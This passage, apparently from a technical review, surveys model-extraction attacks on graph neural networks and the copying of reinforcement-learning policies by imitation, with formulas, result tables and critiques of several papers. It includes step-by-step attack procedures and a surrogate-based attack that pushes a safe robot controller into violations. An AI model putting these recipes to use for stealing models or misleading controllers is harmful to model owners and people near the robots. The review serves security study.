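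Later attacks differ in what the attacker already has and what the target returns. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) also classifies them by these two distinctions. Query budgets are hard to compare across papers because one query can contain a whole graph and return a label for every node in it, so a budget of 100 queries can mean 100 labels in one paper and 25,000 in another.

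### Filling in missing features and links

*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers three things an attacker might have: the features of some nodes in the target's graph, the links around them, and a shadow graph from the same field. The possible combinations give seven settings. The targets were two-layer graph convolutional networks that classified papers and returned only labels.

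An attacker who knows the features and links of the queried nodes still lacks their neighbours' features. The attack invents these from other nodes nearby:

x′ = α · m₁ + (1 − α) · m₂

Here m₁ is the average of xⱼ/Dⱼ over the known nodes one link away, where xⱼ is a known node's feature list and Dⱼ is its number of links. m₂ is the same average over the known nodes two links away, and α sets the balance between near and far nodes. The surrogate then trains on both the real and invented features, but only the queried nodes have labels.

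An attacker who has node features but no links builds a substitute graph, adjusting its links so that a GNN trained on it classifies well. If the attacker has links but no features, they give each node an identity number in place of features. A surrogate trained on these numbers can classify only the nodes of the target's graph.

The table gives accuracy and fidelity in percent. Without a shadow graph, the attacker queried about a quarter of the nodes (roughly 680 on Cora and 4,900 on Pubmed). With a shadow graph, the attacker obtained about a tenth of the nodes, except in the setting with no queries. The shadow-graph tests used different target models, trained on part of each graph.

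| What the attacker has | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Target's accuracy* | 81.6 | 71.3 | 80.0 |
| Features and links | 79.9 / 89.6 | 68.4 / 84.8 | 73.6 / 89.0 |
| Features | 79.8 / 82.5 | 70.8 / 75.4 | 75.1 / 85.7 |
| Links | 76.2 / 80.9 | 54.8 / 60.2 | 65.2 / 72.8 |
| *Target's accuracy, shadow-graph tests* | 81.6 | 69.7 | 80.6 |
| Shadow graph, no queries | 80.9 / 79.0 | 69.2 / 71.4 | 79.9 / 81.8 |
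| Shadow graph, features and links | 80.1 / 79.0 | 70.8 / 73.6 | 80.0 / 83.7 |
| Shadow graph and features | 83.2 / 80.7 | 69.9 / 72.7 | 79.9 / 81.8 |
| Shadow graph and links | 80.0 / 79.1 | 64.9 / 73.1 | 73.7 / 81.3 |

On Cora, using the substitute graph raised accuracy from 57.7% to 79.8% and fidelity from 59.0% to 82.5%, compared with training on the same features without any graph. On Pubmed, it raised accuracy by only 2.4 points but fidelity by almost 10. Inventing features for the neighbours raised fidelity by only 2.7 points on Cora and 3.2 on Citeseer, and left accuracy almost unchanged.

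### Copying a network that accepts new graphs

An attacker copying an inductive GNN doesn't need nodes from the target's own graph. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) assumed that the attacker has other nodes from the same dataset, with or without the links between them. The target returns a posterior, an embedding (the row of numbers that the network computes for a node before classifying it) or a pair of coordinates for plotting the node on a chart. Combining the two cases with the three kinds of output gives six attacks.

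The surrogate has two parts, and the attack trains them one after the other. The first part is a GNN that learns to reproduce the target's answers, whatever their type. It minimises

L_R = (1/n) Σᵥ ‖ĥᵥ − rᵥ‖

where n is the number of queried nodes, rᵥ is the target's answer about node v, ĥᵥ is the surrogate's output for that node, and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. If the target returns (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogate produces (0.6, 0.5), this node adds 0.5 to the sum.

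The attack then freezes the GNN and trains a small classifier, O, on its outputs, minimising

L_P = −(1/n) Σᵥ ln O(ĥᵥ)[cᵥ]

where O(ĥᵥ)[cᵥ] is the probability that the classifier gives to the node's true class, cᵥ. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the classifier learns to favour the true class.

If the links are missing, the attacker builds a graph before sending any queries. The attacker connects each node to 24 others with similar features, then adjusts the links while training a GNN to classify the nodes.

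The table shows accuracy and fidelity in percent when the target was a graph attention network and the surrogate was based on GraphSAGE. The attacker queried 30% of the nodes in each dataset, or about 900 to 10,300 nodes.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Embeddings | Posteriors | Chart coordinates | Posteriors, links missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 83.8 | 79.3 / 83.5 | 78.7 / 82.7 | 68.2 / 69.0 | 78.2 / 83.2 |
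| Pubmed | 90.5 | 87.5 / 90.5 | 86.9 / 89.8 | 74.3 / 73.3 | 86.7 / 89.7 |
| Citeseer | 91.0 | 87.7 / 89.8 | 86.6 / 88.7 | 69.1 / 66.7 | 86.8 / 89.6 |
| Coauthor | 96.5 | 94.4 / 94.8 | 95.0 / 95.5 | 81.6 / 81.7 | 95.4 / 95.8 |
| ACM | 93.5 | 87.4 / 88.8 | 91.4 / 93.1 | 88.7 / 90.3 | 92.7 / 93.4 |
| Amazon | 95.3 | 90.6 / 91.8 | 92.5 / 93.1 | 72.0 / 72.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 |

The attacker lost very little fidelity without the links. When the target returned posteriors, average fidelity was 90.5% with the links and 90.1% without them. This depended on building a good substitute for the missing links. On Citeseer, when the target returned embeddings, the learned graph gave an accuracy of 87.9%, compared with 73.7% for a graph that linked similar nodes and 41.1% for random links. There is reason for caution about such results, because Song, Jia and Palanisamy found that the code of most earlier attacks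 gives the target the full graph.

Larger query budgets helped only a little. On Pubmed, Shen and colleagues increased the share of nodes queried from 3% of the dataset to 27%, and accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.0%. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proposed a different method that uses the same kinds of model output, with mixed results. On ACM, with posteriors, the older attack did better on eight of nine measurements.

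### Copying without any real data

Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, dropped the assumption that the attacker has real nodes. Their attack, StealGNN, invents its own graphs and needs only labels in return. It repeats these steps:

1. A generator turns random noise into a table of node features, with values between −1 and 1.
2. It links nodes whose features are similar enough. Another version learns the links directly.
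3. The attacker sends the graph to the target and records a label for each node.
4. The surrogate trains to match those labels.
5. The generator trains to produce graphs on which the surrogate and the target disagree.

In symbols, the surrogate S and the generator G play a game against each other:

min_S max_G E_z[D(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

T is the target, z is the noise, D measures disagreement, and E_z is the average over the noise. The competition helps because the surrogate learns nothing from graphs it already labels the same way as the target.

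To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when the graph changes slightly, but can't see the target's inner workings. One version of StealGNN estimates this with extra queries about slightly altered graphs. But a small change often leaves all of the target's labels the same, and the estimate then reflects only the surrogate. Another version uses the surrogate alone. The last version trains two surrogates and rewards the generator for graphs on which they disagree.

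StealGNN's budget is 100 queries, but each query is a whole graph. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* counts 250 nodes per graph, so the budget amounts to 25,000 labels, more than the number of papers in the Pubmed citation graph. When that paper limited StealGNN to 100 labels, its accuracy ranged from 13.6% on a Reddit graph to 55.5% on Physics, a network of physics researchers. These results don't show how well StealGNN works with its intended budget.

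The attacker also needs a service that accepts entire invented graphs. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues give a bank's fraud detector as an example of a model with confidential training data, but a bank is unlikely to let outsiders submit an invented network of customers and transactions.

### Copying with 100 labels or fewer

Most of these attacks use their queries to train the whole surrogate. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* needs fewer queries because it obtains most of the surrogate without querying the target. The attacker has an unlabelled graph from the same dataset as the target's graph.

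The attack uses an untrained GNN with random weights against an inductive target. Its layers still mix each node's features with those of its neighbours, and nodes that differ before the mixing usually differ afterwards. An untrained GNN works less well against a transductive target, so the attacker trains it on the unlabelled graph, for example to reconstruct hidden parts of the data.

The attacker then divides the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries and asks for the label of the node nearest each cluster's centre. The attacker uses these labels to train a small classifier on top of the GNN. On the Physics dataset, the attack took about six seconds on an ordinary processor.

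The table gives accuracy and fidelity in percent for 100 labels. The targets were five-layer GraphSAGE networks. Shen and colleagues' attack also received the target's embeddings.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Whole GNN trained, random queries | Untrained GNN, random queries | Untrained GNN, chosen queries | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 47.0 / 47.0 | 76.9 / 77.0 | 82.5 / 82.7 | 77.2 / 77.0 |
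| CS | 93.9 | 73.6 / 74.5 | 74.2 / 74.5 | 78.4 / 79.2 | 77.7 / 78.7 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 89.9 / 91.1 | 86.0 / 87.8 | 91.2 / 92.7 | 90.6 / 91.6 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 81.2 / 83.3 | 85.0 / 87.8 | 86.8 / 89.8 | 84.4 / 86.3 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 61.6 / 71.0 | 63.0 / 71.4 | 65.5 / 73.6 | 64.9 / 81.0 |

Selecting the queries instead of drawing them at random raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but the selection method mattered a great deal. On the Physics dataset, querying the nodes with the most uncertain predictions gave only 56.4% accuracy, probably because such nodes are often unusual and represent few others.

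The paper's main comparison is less convincing. It states that the best existing method needs about 5,000 queries to match the new attack's 91% accuracy on Physics, but in the paper's own experiments, the attack by Shen and colleagues reached 90.6% with 100 queries once it used the same type of surrogate as the new attack. The new attack's real advantage is that it needs only labels.

Against transductive targets, the attack used 10 labels, few enough to pass the strictest nonzero query limits in Grosse and colleagues' survey. On Cora, one surrogate design had an accuracy of 39.1% when it learned only from the target's answers to 10 random queries. Training on the unlabelled graph raised this to 52.7%, and choosing the queries raised it to 57.7%, still far below the target's 83.3%.

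The clustering method picks all its nodes before it receives any answers, while CEGA, another attack from 2025, uses earlier answers to choose later nodes. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, cite CEGA as evidence that adaptive queries can produce a close copy of a model with limited access to it.

An attacker could also learn more from each query if the service explains its predictions. Suppose a one-layer GNN computes a score for a class by multiplying the averaged features by a list of weights, w. Some explanations show how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. For a neighbour v of node u, those values are Â_uv · w. An attacker who built the query graph knows Â_uv and can divide by it to get every weight for that class from one explanation. For deeper networks, the values describe the model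 only near the queried input, so the attacker would need many more explanations. Wu, Yang and colleagues cite a gradient-based method that extracts a two-layer network without a graph by choosing its inputs carefully.

### Graph foundation models

A graph foundation model trains on many graphs and can then classify nodes in new graphs without further training. Xu and colleagues attacked GraphCLIP, which pairs a graph encoder with a text encoder. The graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for each label, written as a phrase such as "a paper about deep learning". GraphCLIP gives the node the label whose embedding is most similar to the node's.

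The text encoder is public, so the attacker only has to copy the graph encoder. They send public graphs to the target, record the embeddings and train a surrogate to reproduce them by minimising the squared distance. The attacker doesn't need the graph descriptions that GraphCLIP's developers used to match the two encoders.

Xu and colleagues prove that a close enough copy will usually choose the same labels. They assume that the surrogate's embedding is within ε of the target's for every queried node, and that each new node is within ε of some queried node under both encoders. The two models can then disagree only where the target's chosen label leads the surrogate's choice by less than 6ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.06 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

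They tested three surrogates on seven graphs that GraphCLIP had not trained on, with no limit on queries. The table shows averages.

| Model | Parameters | Training time | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | 128 million | 56 hours | 62.4% | – |
| Smaller graph transformer | 11.1 million | 5 minutes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Graph attention network | 2.9 million | 2.3 minutes | 62.0% | 83.0% |
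| Graph convolutional network | 1.0 million | 1.8 minutes | 61.8% | 80.2% |

The graph attention network's accuracy is 0.44 points below GraphCLIP's. The paper gives the gap as 0.15 points, which does not match its own results for the seven graphs, but the copy is close in accuracy by either figure. The graph transformer has the lowest accuracy but the highest fidelity, so it would be the worst choice for an attacker who wants an accurate model and the best for one who wants to imitate the original in order to prepare further attacks on it.

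When queries were limited, their source mattered more than their number. On three graphs of papers and Wikipedia articles, a graph attention network trained on 100 queries from a large arXiv graph had an average accuracy of 62.8% and a fidelity of 73.2%. With 1,000 queries from Pubmed, the figures were 53.3% and 64.3%, even though GraphCLIP had trained on Pubmed. Pubmed covers a narrow medical subject, so queries from it probably reveal little about how the model handles other fields.

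In another test, the attacker knew the features of only 10% of the nodes in most graphs and made up features for the others. The graph transformer's fidelity was 90.4%, higher than when the attacker had all the real features. In both tests, this surrogate was trained for only two passes through the data, so the main results may understate how closely it can copy the target.

This attack needs so few resources because the service returns embeddings, which contain much more information than labels. Some of GraphCLIP's ability also comes from the public text encoder, which an attacker could apply to each node's text without querying GraphCLIP. Comparing the accuracy of that method with GraphCLIP's would show how much there was to steal.

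### Stolen knowledge or an easy task?

A surrogate can score well because it learned from the target or because the task is easy to learn from other data. The shadow-graph tests by Wu, Yang and colleagues help to separate these explanations. The attacker who sent no queries trained on a labelled graph from the same field and came within 0.7 points of the target's accuracy on all three citation graphs. Adding queries, with the features and links of the queried nodes, changed accuracy by −0.8, 1.6 and 0.1 points and fidelity by 0, 2.2 and 1.9 points, so an attacker who already had such a graph would gain little by stealing the model.

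The target's answers are more useful for reconnaissance. Surrogates trained on those answers and on the queried nodes' features and links agreed with the target more often than they were right, by 9.7 points on Cora, 16.4 on Citeseer and 15.4 on Pubmed. For surrogates that never queried the target, the difference was between −1.9 and 2.2 points. The two groups had different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first group learned the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

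The targets in these tests also needed little labelled data. The Pubmed model learned from 60 labelled papers, while the attacker who copied it collected about 4,900 labels. Anyone who could label 60 papers could have trained a similar model. Copying would save an attacker much more if each label required a laboratory experiment or a fraud investigation.

Shen and colleagues argue that queries help, because their surrogates reached 89.8% to 92.4% fidelity on Pubmed when the target returned posteriors, compared with 81.8% for the earlier attack without queries. But the two attacks used different targets and training data. Shen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the true class of every queried node, about 5,900 on Pubmed, and those labels alone could train a classifier. A fairer test would train the same surrogate with and without the target's answers.

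High accuracy in both models also guarantees high fidelity. On Coauthor, the target was right 96.5% of the time and the surrogate 95.0%, so they had to agree on at least 91.5% of the nodes even if they never made a mistake on the same one. The measured fidelity was 95.5%, and only the four points above that minimum can indicate whether the surrogate copied the target's errors.

Some standard datasets barely require a trained GNN. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* cites an earlier result in which a network with random weights and a trained classifier was 93.3% accurate on Reddit, compared with 94.0% when the whole network was trained. In a test on Physics, removing every link reduced the target's accuracy from 96% to 95% and the surrogate's from 90.0% to 77.3%, so the links were more useful to an attacker with few labels than to the target.

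*Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* identifies homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, as the main factor in whether an attack without the graph's links succeeds. When linked nodes are alike, an attacker can build a substitute graph by guessing many of the missing links from the nodes' features. This works well for citation graphs because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. It would work poorly for a graph whose links mostly join unlike nodes, such as buyers and sellers.

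## How can a policy be copied by watching it act?

An attacker can copy a policy with imitation-learning methods, which come largely from robotics. The agent being copied, called the expert, was often a person in that field, but the methods also work when the expert is another policy. Some need only a recording of the target policy acting, while others need further answers from it or access to its environment.

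### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning treats copying as ordinary classification. The states are the inputs, the target's actions are the labels, and training minimises

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where n is the number of recorded pairs and π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the action the target took. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out, every version of this method shares the weakness described in the first section: the recording doesn't cover states that the surrogate reaches only through its own errors.

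Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the target at a rate ε, averaged over the states that the target visits. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π̂ is the surrogate and π* is the target. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps in total.

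For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound T²ε is 1,000, which is the loss from failing at every step, so it excludes no outcome. The actual loss depends on how well the surrogate recovers from mistakes. The table gives the expected number of lost steps for ε = 0.001 under different assumptions about recovery. The last column assumes that the step with the first mistake and all later steps are lost.

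| Steps in the episode | T²ε | One step lost per mistake | Ten steps lost per mistake | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 5 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 368 |

Without recovery, an episode ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps. Pole balancing usually falls between these cases. One wrong push rarely drops the pole, but the surrogate has to be able to correct the lean that follows.

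### Asking the target for corrections

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". An attacker would use it as follows:

1. Record the target and train a first surrogate by cloning.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the target what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the recording and retrain on all of it.
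5. Repeat, and keep the surrogate that does best.

Apart from a constant, the bound on the extra cost falls from T²ε to uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the surrogates reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over right after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound equals u, which is 1 if a mistake loses one step and 10 if the target needs ten steps to recover. If the target cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the correction does not improve the bound. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

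Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a cloned driver didn't improve as a human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the driver stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before each obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of how to get free and often got stuck. DAgger supplied those examples, and its best player covered an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

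*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. But DAgger requires more access than cloning, because someone watching a robot in the street can't find out what it would have done somewhere else. An attacker who can send chosen states to the target can run the surrogate in a simulator and query the target at each state the surrogate reaches.

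### When a recording is enough

Cloning often does better than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can keep the extra cost proportional to T when the target is deterministic and applies the same rule at every step. Their analysis bounds the chance that the surrogate departs from the target anywhere in an episode, rather than its error at each step. If that chance is 1%, the surrogate loses at most 10 steps of a 1,000-step episode on average, even if it never recovers. The chance shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded episodes, provided that the attacker's type of model can represent the target exactly.

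Foster and colleagues also cloned policies trained with reinforcement learning to control a simulated two-legged walker and to play the Atari game BeamRider. After they adjusted for episode length, the clones' shortfall in reward didn't grow as episodes got longer.

The theory is less favourable to attackers when actions are continuous, such as motor torques. A surrogate can match a left or right push exactly, but it will almost always get a torque slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their result covers smooth, deterministic surrogates trained only on recordings, without knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. In their experiments, surrogates did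 better if they committed to several actions at a time or used a diffusion model. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also avoid the problem.

This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walker had continuous actions but showed no such growth. An attacker with a simulator can avoid the problem, because the proof assumes the attacker doesn't know how the environment responds. If the target's answers are noisy, recordings are again a poor substitute for interaction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that learning from recordings alone can depend exponentially on the episode's length, while learning with feedback on one's own attempts depends on it polynomially.

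### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, in which the surrogate practises in the environment without asking the target anything. A second network, the discriminator D, sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the surrogate and not from the target. The two networks play a game:

min_π̂ max_D E_π̂[ln D(s, a)] + E_π*[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π̂)

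The first average is over pairs from running the surrogate, and the second is over recorded pairs from the target. H(π̂) measures how random the surrogate's actions are, and λ sets how much the training encourages randomness. λ was zero in most of the experiments.

The surrogate learns by reinforcement learning, with −ln D(s, a) as its reward, where D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state-action pair came from the surrogate. The reward is 2.30 when that probability is 10% and 0.11 when it is 90%. Suppose the surrogate lets the pole lean 10 degrees, which the target never does. The discriminator can easily recognise those states as the surrogate's, so the reward stays low until the pole is upright again. The surrogate can therefore learn to recover without seeing the target recover.

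Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with reinforcement learning and recorded trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder physics tasks. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 0.6. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, which uses a simulated arm, and did well on four other tasks when it had enough recordings.

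GAIL doesn't need the environment's reward, so a thief avoids the work of designing one. But the copy needs about as much practice in the environment as the original policy needed in training.

### Copies that help to mislead the original

Behzadan and Hsu built their surrogates with a method that combines imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. The surrogate learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. For each recorded pair, one part of the training reduces

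max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where a* is the target's action, l(a*) is 0, and l(a) is 0.8 for any other action. This loss reaches zero only when the target's action leads all the others by at least 0.8. Other parts fit Q to the recorded rewards, and the surrogate then continues training in the attacker's own simulator.

The smallest recording had 1,000 steps, or two full episodes, but the surrogates then practised for up to 100,000 steps, and much of their skill probably came from that practice. They still hadn't converged to a good policy, but they were useful for finding small input changes that misled the target. The table shows how many times per 500-step episode a change found on the surrogate also altered the target's action. The three algorithms that trained the targets are DQN, which learns Q values, and A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly with the help of a network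 that estimates rewards.

| Target's training algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

More observations helped against all three targets, which suggests that the surrogates learned something about the particular policies they watched. But Behzadan and Hsu did not test a surrogate that had never observed the target. They cite earlier evidence that misleading inputs can transfer between policies trained separately in the same environment, so some of these successes might not have required copying.

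Another attack used the surrogate to decide when to tamper with the target's inputs. On average, 6 to 11 changes per episode lowered the target's score by 478 to 491 of a possible 500 points. Those scores mean that the episodes lasted only about 9 to 22 steps, so the attack was less efficient than the number of changes suggests. In the most extreme case, the attacker tampered with about 8.5 of 9 steps. The experiment also assumes that every change makes the target take the action the attacker wants.

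### Guessing the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues argue that a surrogate works best if it is trained with the same family of algorithm as the target, so their attacker guesses that family from the target's actions before copying the policy.

The attacker first trains practice policies with five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR). Chen and colleagues kept 50 policies per algorithm whose rewards exceeded a threshold and recorded 50 action sequences from each, which gave 12,500 sequences for pole balancing and another 12,500 for the Atari game Pong. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then learned to identify the algorithm from 200 actions, without access to the states.

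For pole balancing, the classifier's accuracy averaged 82.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing. It correctly classified 99% of the sequences from PPO and 95% of those from DQN, but only 54% of those from ACER. A simpler neural network not built for sequences averaged 60%. Accuracy was higher on Pong, which has six possible actions instead of two.

The classifier may be less than 82.4% accurate on a new target. Chen and colleagues split the data by sequence, not by policy, so the test set contained sequences from policies that the classifier had seen in training. In a better test, which used new targets with different training settings, average accuracy was 78% to 80% when the learning rate or training time differed and 72% when the target's network had an extra layer.

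The attacker may not need this classifier. Chen and colleagues found that surrogates from the wrong family rarely earned high rewards, and in one example a PPO surrogate never matched an ACER target. But Behzadan and Hsu used the same Q-learning method for all their surrogates, and with 5,000 observations the misleading inputs transferred about as well to the PPO target as to the DQN target. The training algorithm doesn't by itself determine which policies a network can represent, so two different algorithms can in principle produce the same policy.

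### How close was the copy?

After guessing the family, the attacker copies the policy with GAIL. Some attempts failed, so the attacker repeats the copying until a surrogate earns as much reward as the target. Chen and colleagues reported the surrogates' reward and fidelity only for pole balancing, with PPO and DQN surrogates. In one run, the first surrogate earned less than the target and a later one matched it. GAIL doesn't use the environment's reward, but the attacker needs that reward to choose the practice policies and decide which surrogate to keep.

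To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues gave the target and the surrogate the same states, sampled 100 actions from each and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. In the PPO test, the divergence was under 0.05 on 97% of states. That threshold is fairly loose. If the target pushes left 60% of the time in some state and the surrogate pushes left 40% of the time, they favour opposite actions, but their divergence (using natural logarithms) is only 0.02. Two policies that always choose opposite actions have a divergence of 0.69.

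The comparison with an independent policy is stronger evidence of copying. Chen and colleagues trained another policy from scratch with the target's algorithm, and its actions differed from the target's far more than the surrogate's did. The surrogate must therefore have learned some behavior specific to the target, as well as how to balance a pole.

Reward is weaker evidence, because many different policies can balance the pole for a whole episode. By the time the attacker has trained the classifier, they already have 250 policies that do the task well. An attacker who only wants a working policy could stop there. The full attack makes more sense for someone who wants to imitate one particular policy, for instance to prepare a further attack on it.

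On Pong, Chen and colleagues found input changes that misled a surrogate policy and applied them to the target. The changes succeeded more often when the surrogate and target came from the same algorithm family. However, they compared the copies with independently trained policies from other families. A fairer comparison would use an independent policy from the same family, because the shared algorithm might explain the improvement without any copying. They also report that their copies lost the owner's watermark.

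### What the equivalence theorem proves

Chen and colleagues claim that extracting a policy is equivalent to imitation learning, and they support the claim with a theorem. Under their definition, an extraction attack succeeds if it meets two conditions on every sequence of states s₁, …, s_T:

- The total rewards for the target's actions and the surrogate's actions differ by at most δ.
- The average distance between their action distributions is at most ξ.

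The theorem assumes that the attacker already has an imitation algorithm that keeps the average action distance within ε on every sequence, and that the attacker searches the class of policies that contains the target. It also assumes that the total reward at stake where the two policies differ is less than δ. The condition on actions then follows if ε is no larger than ξ. (This inequality is reversed in the paper, but the experiments set ε equal to ξ.) The condition on rewards follows because the reward at stake is less than δ.

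The theorem adds little because it assumes an accurate imitator and concludes that the imitator is accurate. It doesn't show how to find one or how many observations finding one would take. The paper proves only that imitation implies extraction, although the converse follows almost directly from the definitions.

More seriously, the definition evaluates both policies on the same sequence of states, when in reality the surrogate's actions determine which states come next. Pole balancing gives a reward of 1 at every step, whichever way the policy pushes, so on a fixed sequence of states the two totals are equal even if the surrogate pushes at random. A surrogate that drops the pole after ten steps would still meet the condition on rewards. The T²ε bound is more informative because it accounts for the states the surrogate reaches by itself.

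### Larger targets and recent attacks

Extraction research has rarely gone beyond these small tasks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extraction attacks on reinforcement-learning policies as still limited. It covers the attacks of Behzadan and Hsu and of Chen and colleagues, along with Stealthy Imitation, which needs no access to the environment.

The best evidence that larger policies can be copied comes from research that was not about attacks. Ho and Ermon copied a policy for controlling a humanoid body four years before Chen and colleagues copied one for balancing a pole on a cart. Foster and colleagues later cloned a policy for playing Atari. The humanoid and Atari studies both used clean recordings of states and actions, which an outsider watching a commercial robot would not have.

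Attackers commonly use surrogate policies to mislead agents. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), most methods that adapt gradient-based attacks to black-box targets begin by imitating the target. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker instead trains a substitute policy in the same environment, for example a DQN policy in place of an unknown PPO target, and uses it to develop the attack.

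Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers trained to obey safety limits. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment with its reward, but can't query the target for training or for planning the attack. The attacker trains a surrogate in that environment, along with a network that learns to tell the surrogate's states from the recorded ones, much like GAIL's discriminator. The attacker treats states that look unlike the recorded ones as probably unsafe. It then uses another model, which predicts the next state, to search for small changes to the sensor data that should lead to unsafe states.

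In 12 of 15 simulated tests, the attack caused more safety violations than random changes did. It also forced a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 runs with random changes of the same size. But the attacker had to tamper with the robot's perception software, because the attack altered the processed camera data rather than the scene in front of the camera.

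Fan and colleagues also tested attacks that used recordings of a different policy for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies in simulation, these worked about as well as attacks that used recordings of the target itself, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the safety violations the two caused. Making a policy hard to copy closely may therefore give its owner little protection against this kind of attack.

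## Can a policy be copied without access to its environment?

The attacks in the previous section start from states that the target visited or that a simulator produced. An attacker who has neither kind must invent states, often without knowing the scale of the sensor readings.

### Why random queries miss

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* page lists 11 sensor readings, each allowed to range from minus infinity to infinity. A working robot's readings cover a tiny part of that space. By default, Gymnasium ends an episode when the torso's height drops to 0.7 or below, or when its angle leaves the range between −0.2 and 0.2.

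Suppose an attacker draws every reading from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The height is then above 0.7 in 24% of queries and the angle is within its limits in 16%, so only 3.8% of queries meet both. If half the draws for each of the other nine readings were realistic, about one query in 13,000 would resemble a state of the working robot.

A surrogate trained on queries outside the target's normal operating range can match the target's outputs on those queries and still be useless. For example, a controller that keeps a room near 20 degrees might return tanh((20 − s)/5) at temperature s, which levels off at 1 for full heating and −1 for full cooling. In normal use, the room stays between 15 and 25 degrees, and the action varies from 0.76 to −0.76. An attacker who queries temperatures between −2 and 2 degrees gets outputs between 0.998 and 1. A surrogate that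 always returns 1 fits these outputs almost perfectly, but it would never stop heating the room.

Raiman (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Simulator*, copied policies without a simulator or recordings. A second network, the generator, produces states for the original policy (the teacher) to label. Training steers the generator towards states where the teacher is confident, its answers cover the full range of actions, and the copy disagrees with it. The method worked on pole balancing and a simulated humanoid, but Atari games remained an open problem. Steering the generator requires derivatives computed through the teacher's network, so the method isn't a black-box attack.

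Raiman also points out that better agreement on invented states does not necessarily lead to more reward. Some states occur only after a particular series of actions, such as finding a key before opening a door, and an error in one of those states can reduce the reward more than many errors elsewhere.

### How Stealthy Imitation searches for realistic states

Stealthy Imitation, the attack by Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, needs only the target's actions. It describes the states that the target meets in operation by a Gaussian with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each sensor, and it improves these numbers in rounds:

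1. The attacker draws n states from the current Gaussian, sends them to the target and records its actions.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers by behavioural cloning.
3. The attacker trains a discriminator to tell the target's action from the surrogate's action in the same state.
4. The attacker uses the discriminator's scores to give each state a weight, then computes a new mean and variance from the weighted states.
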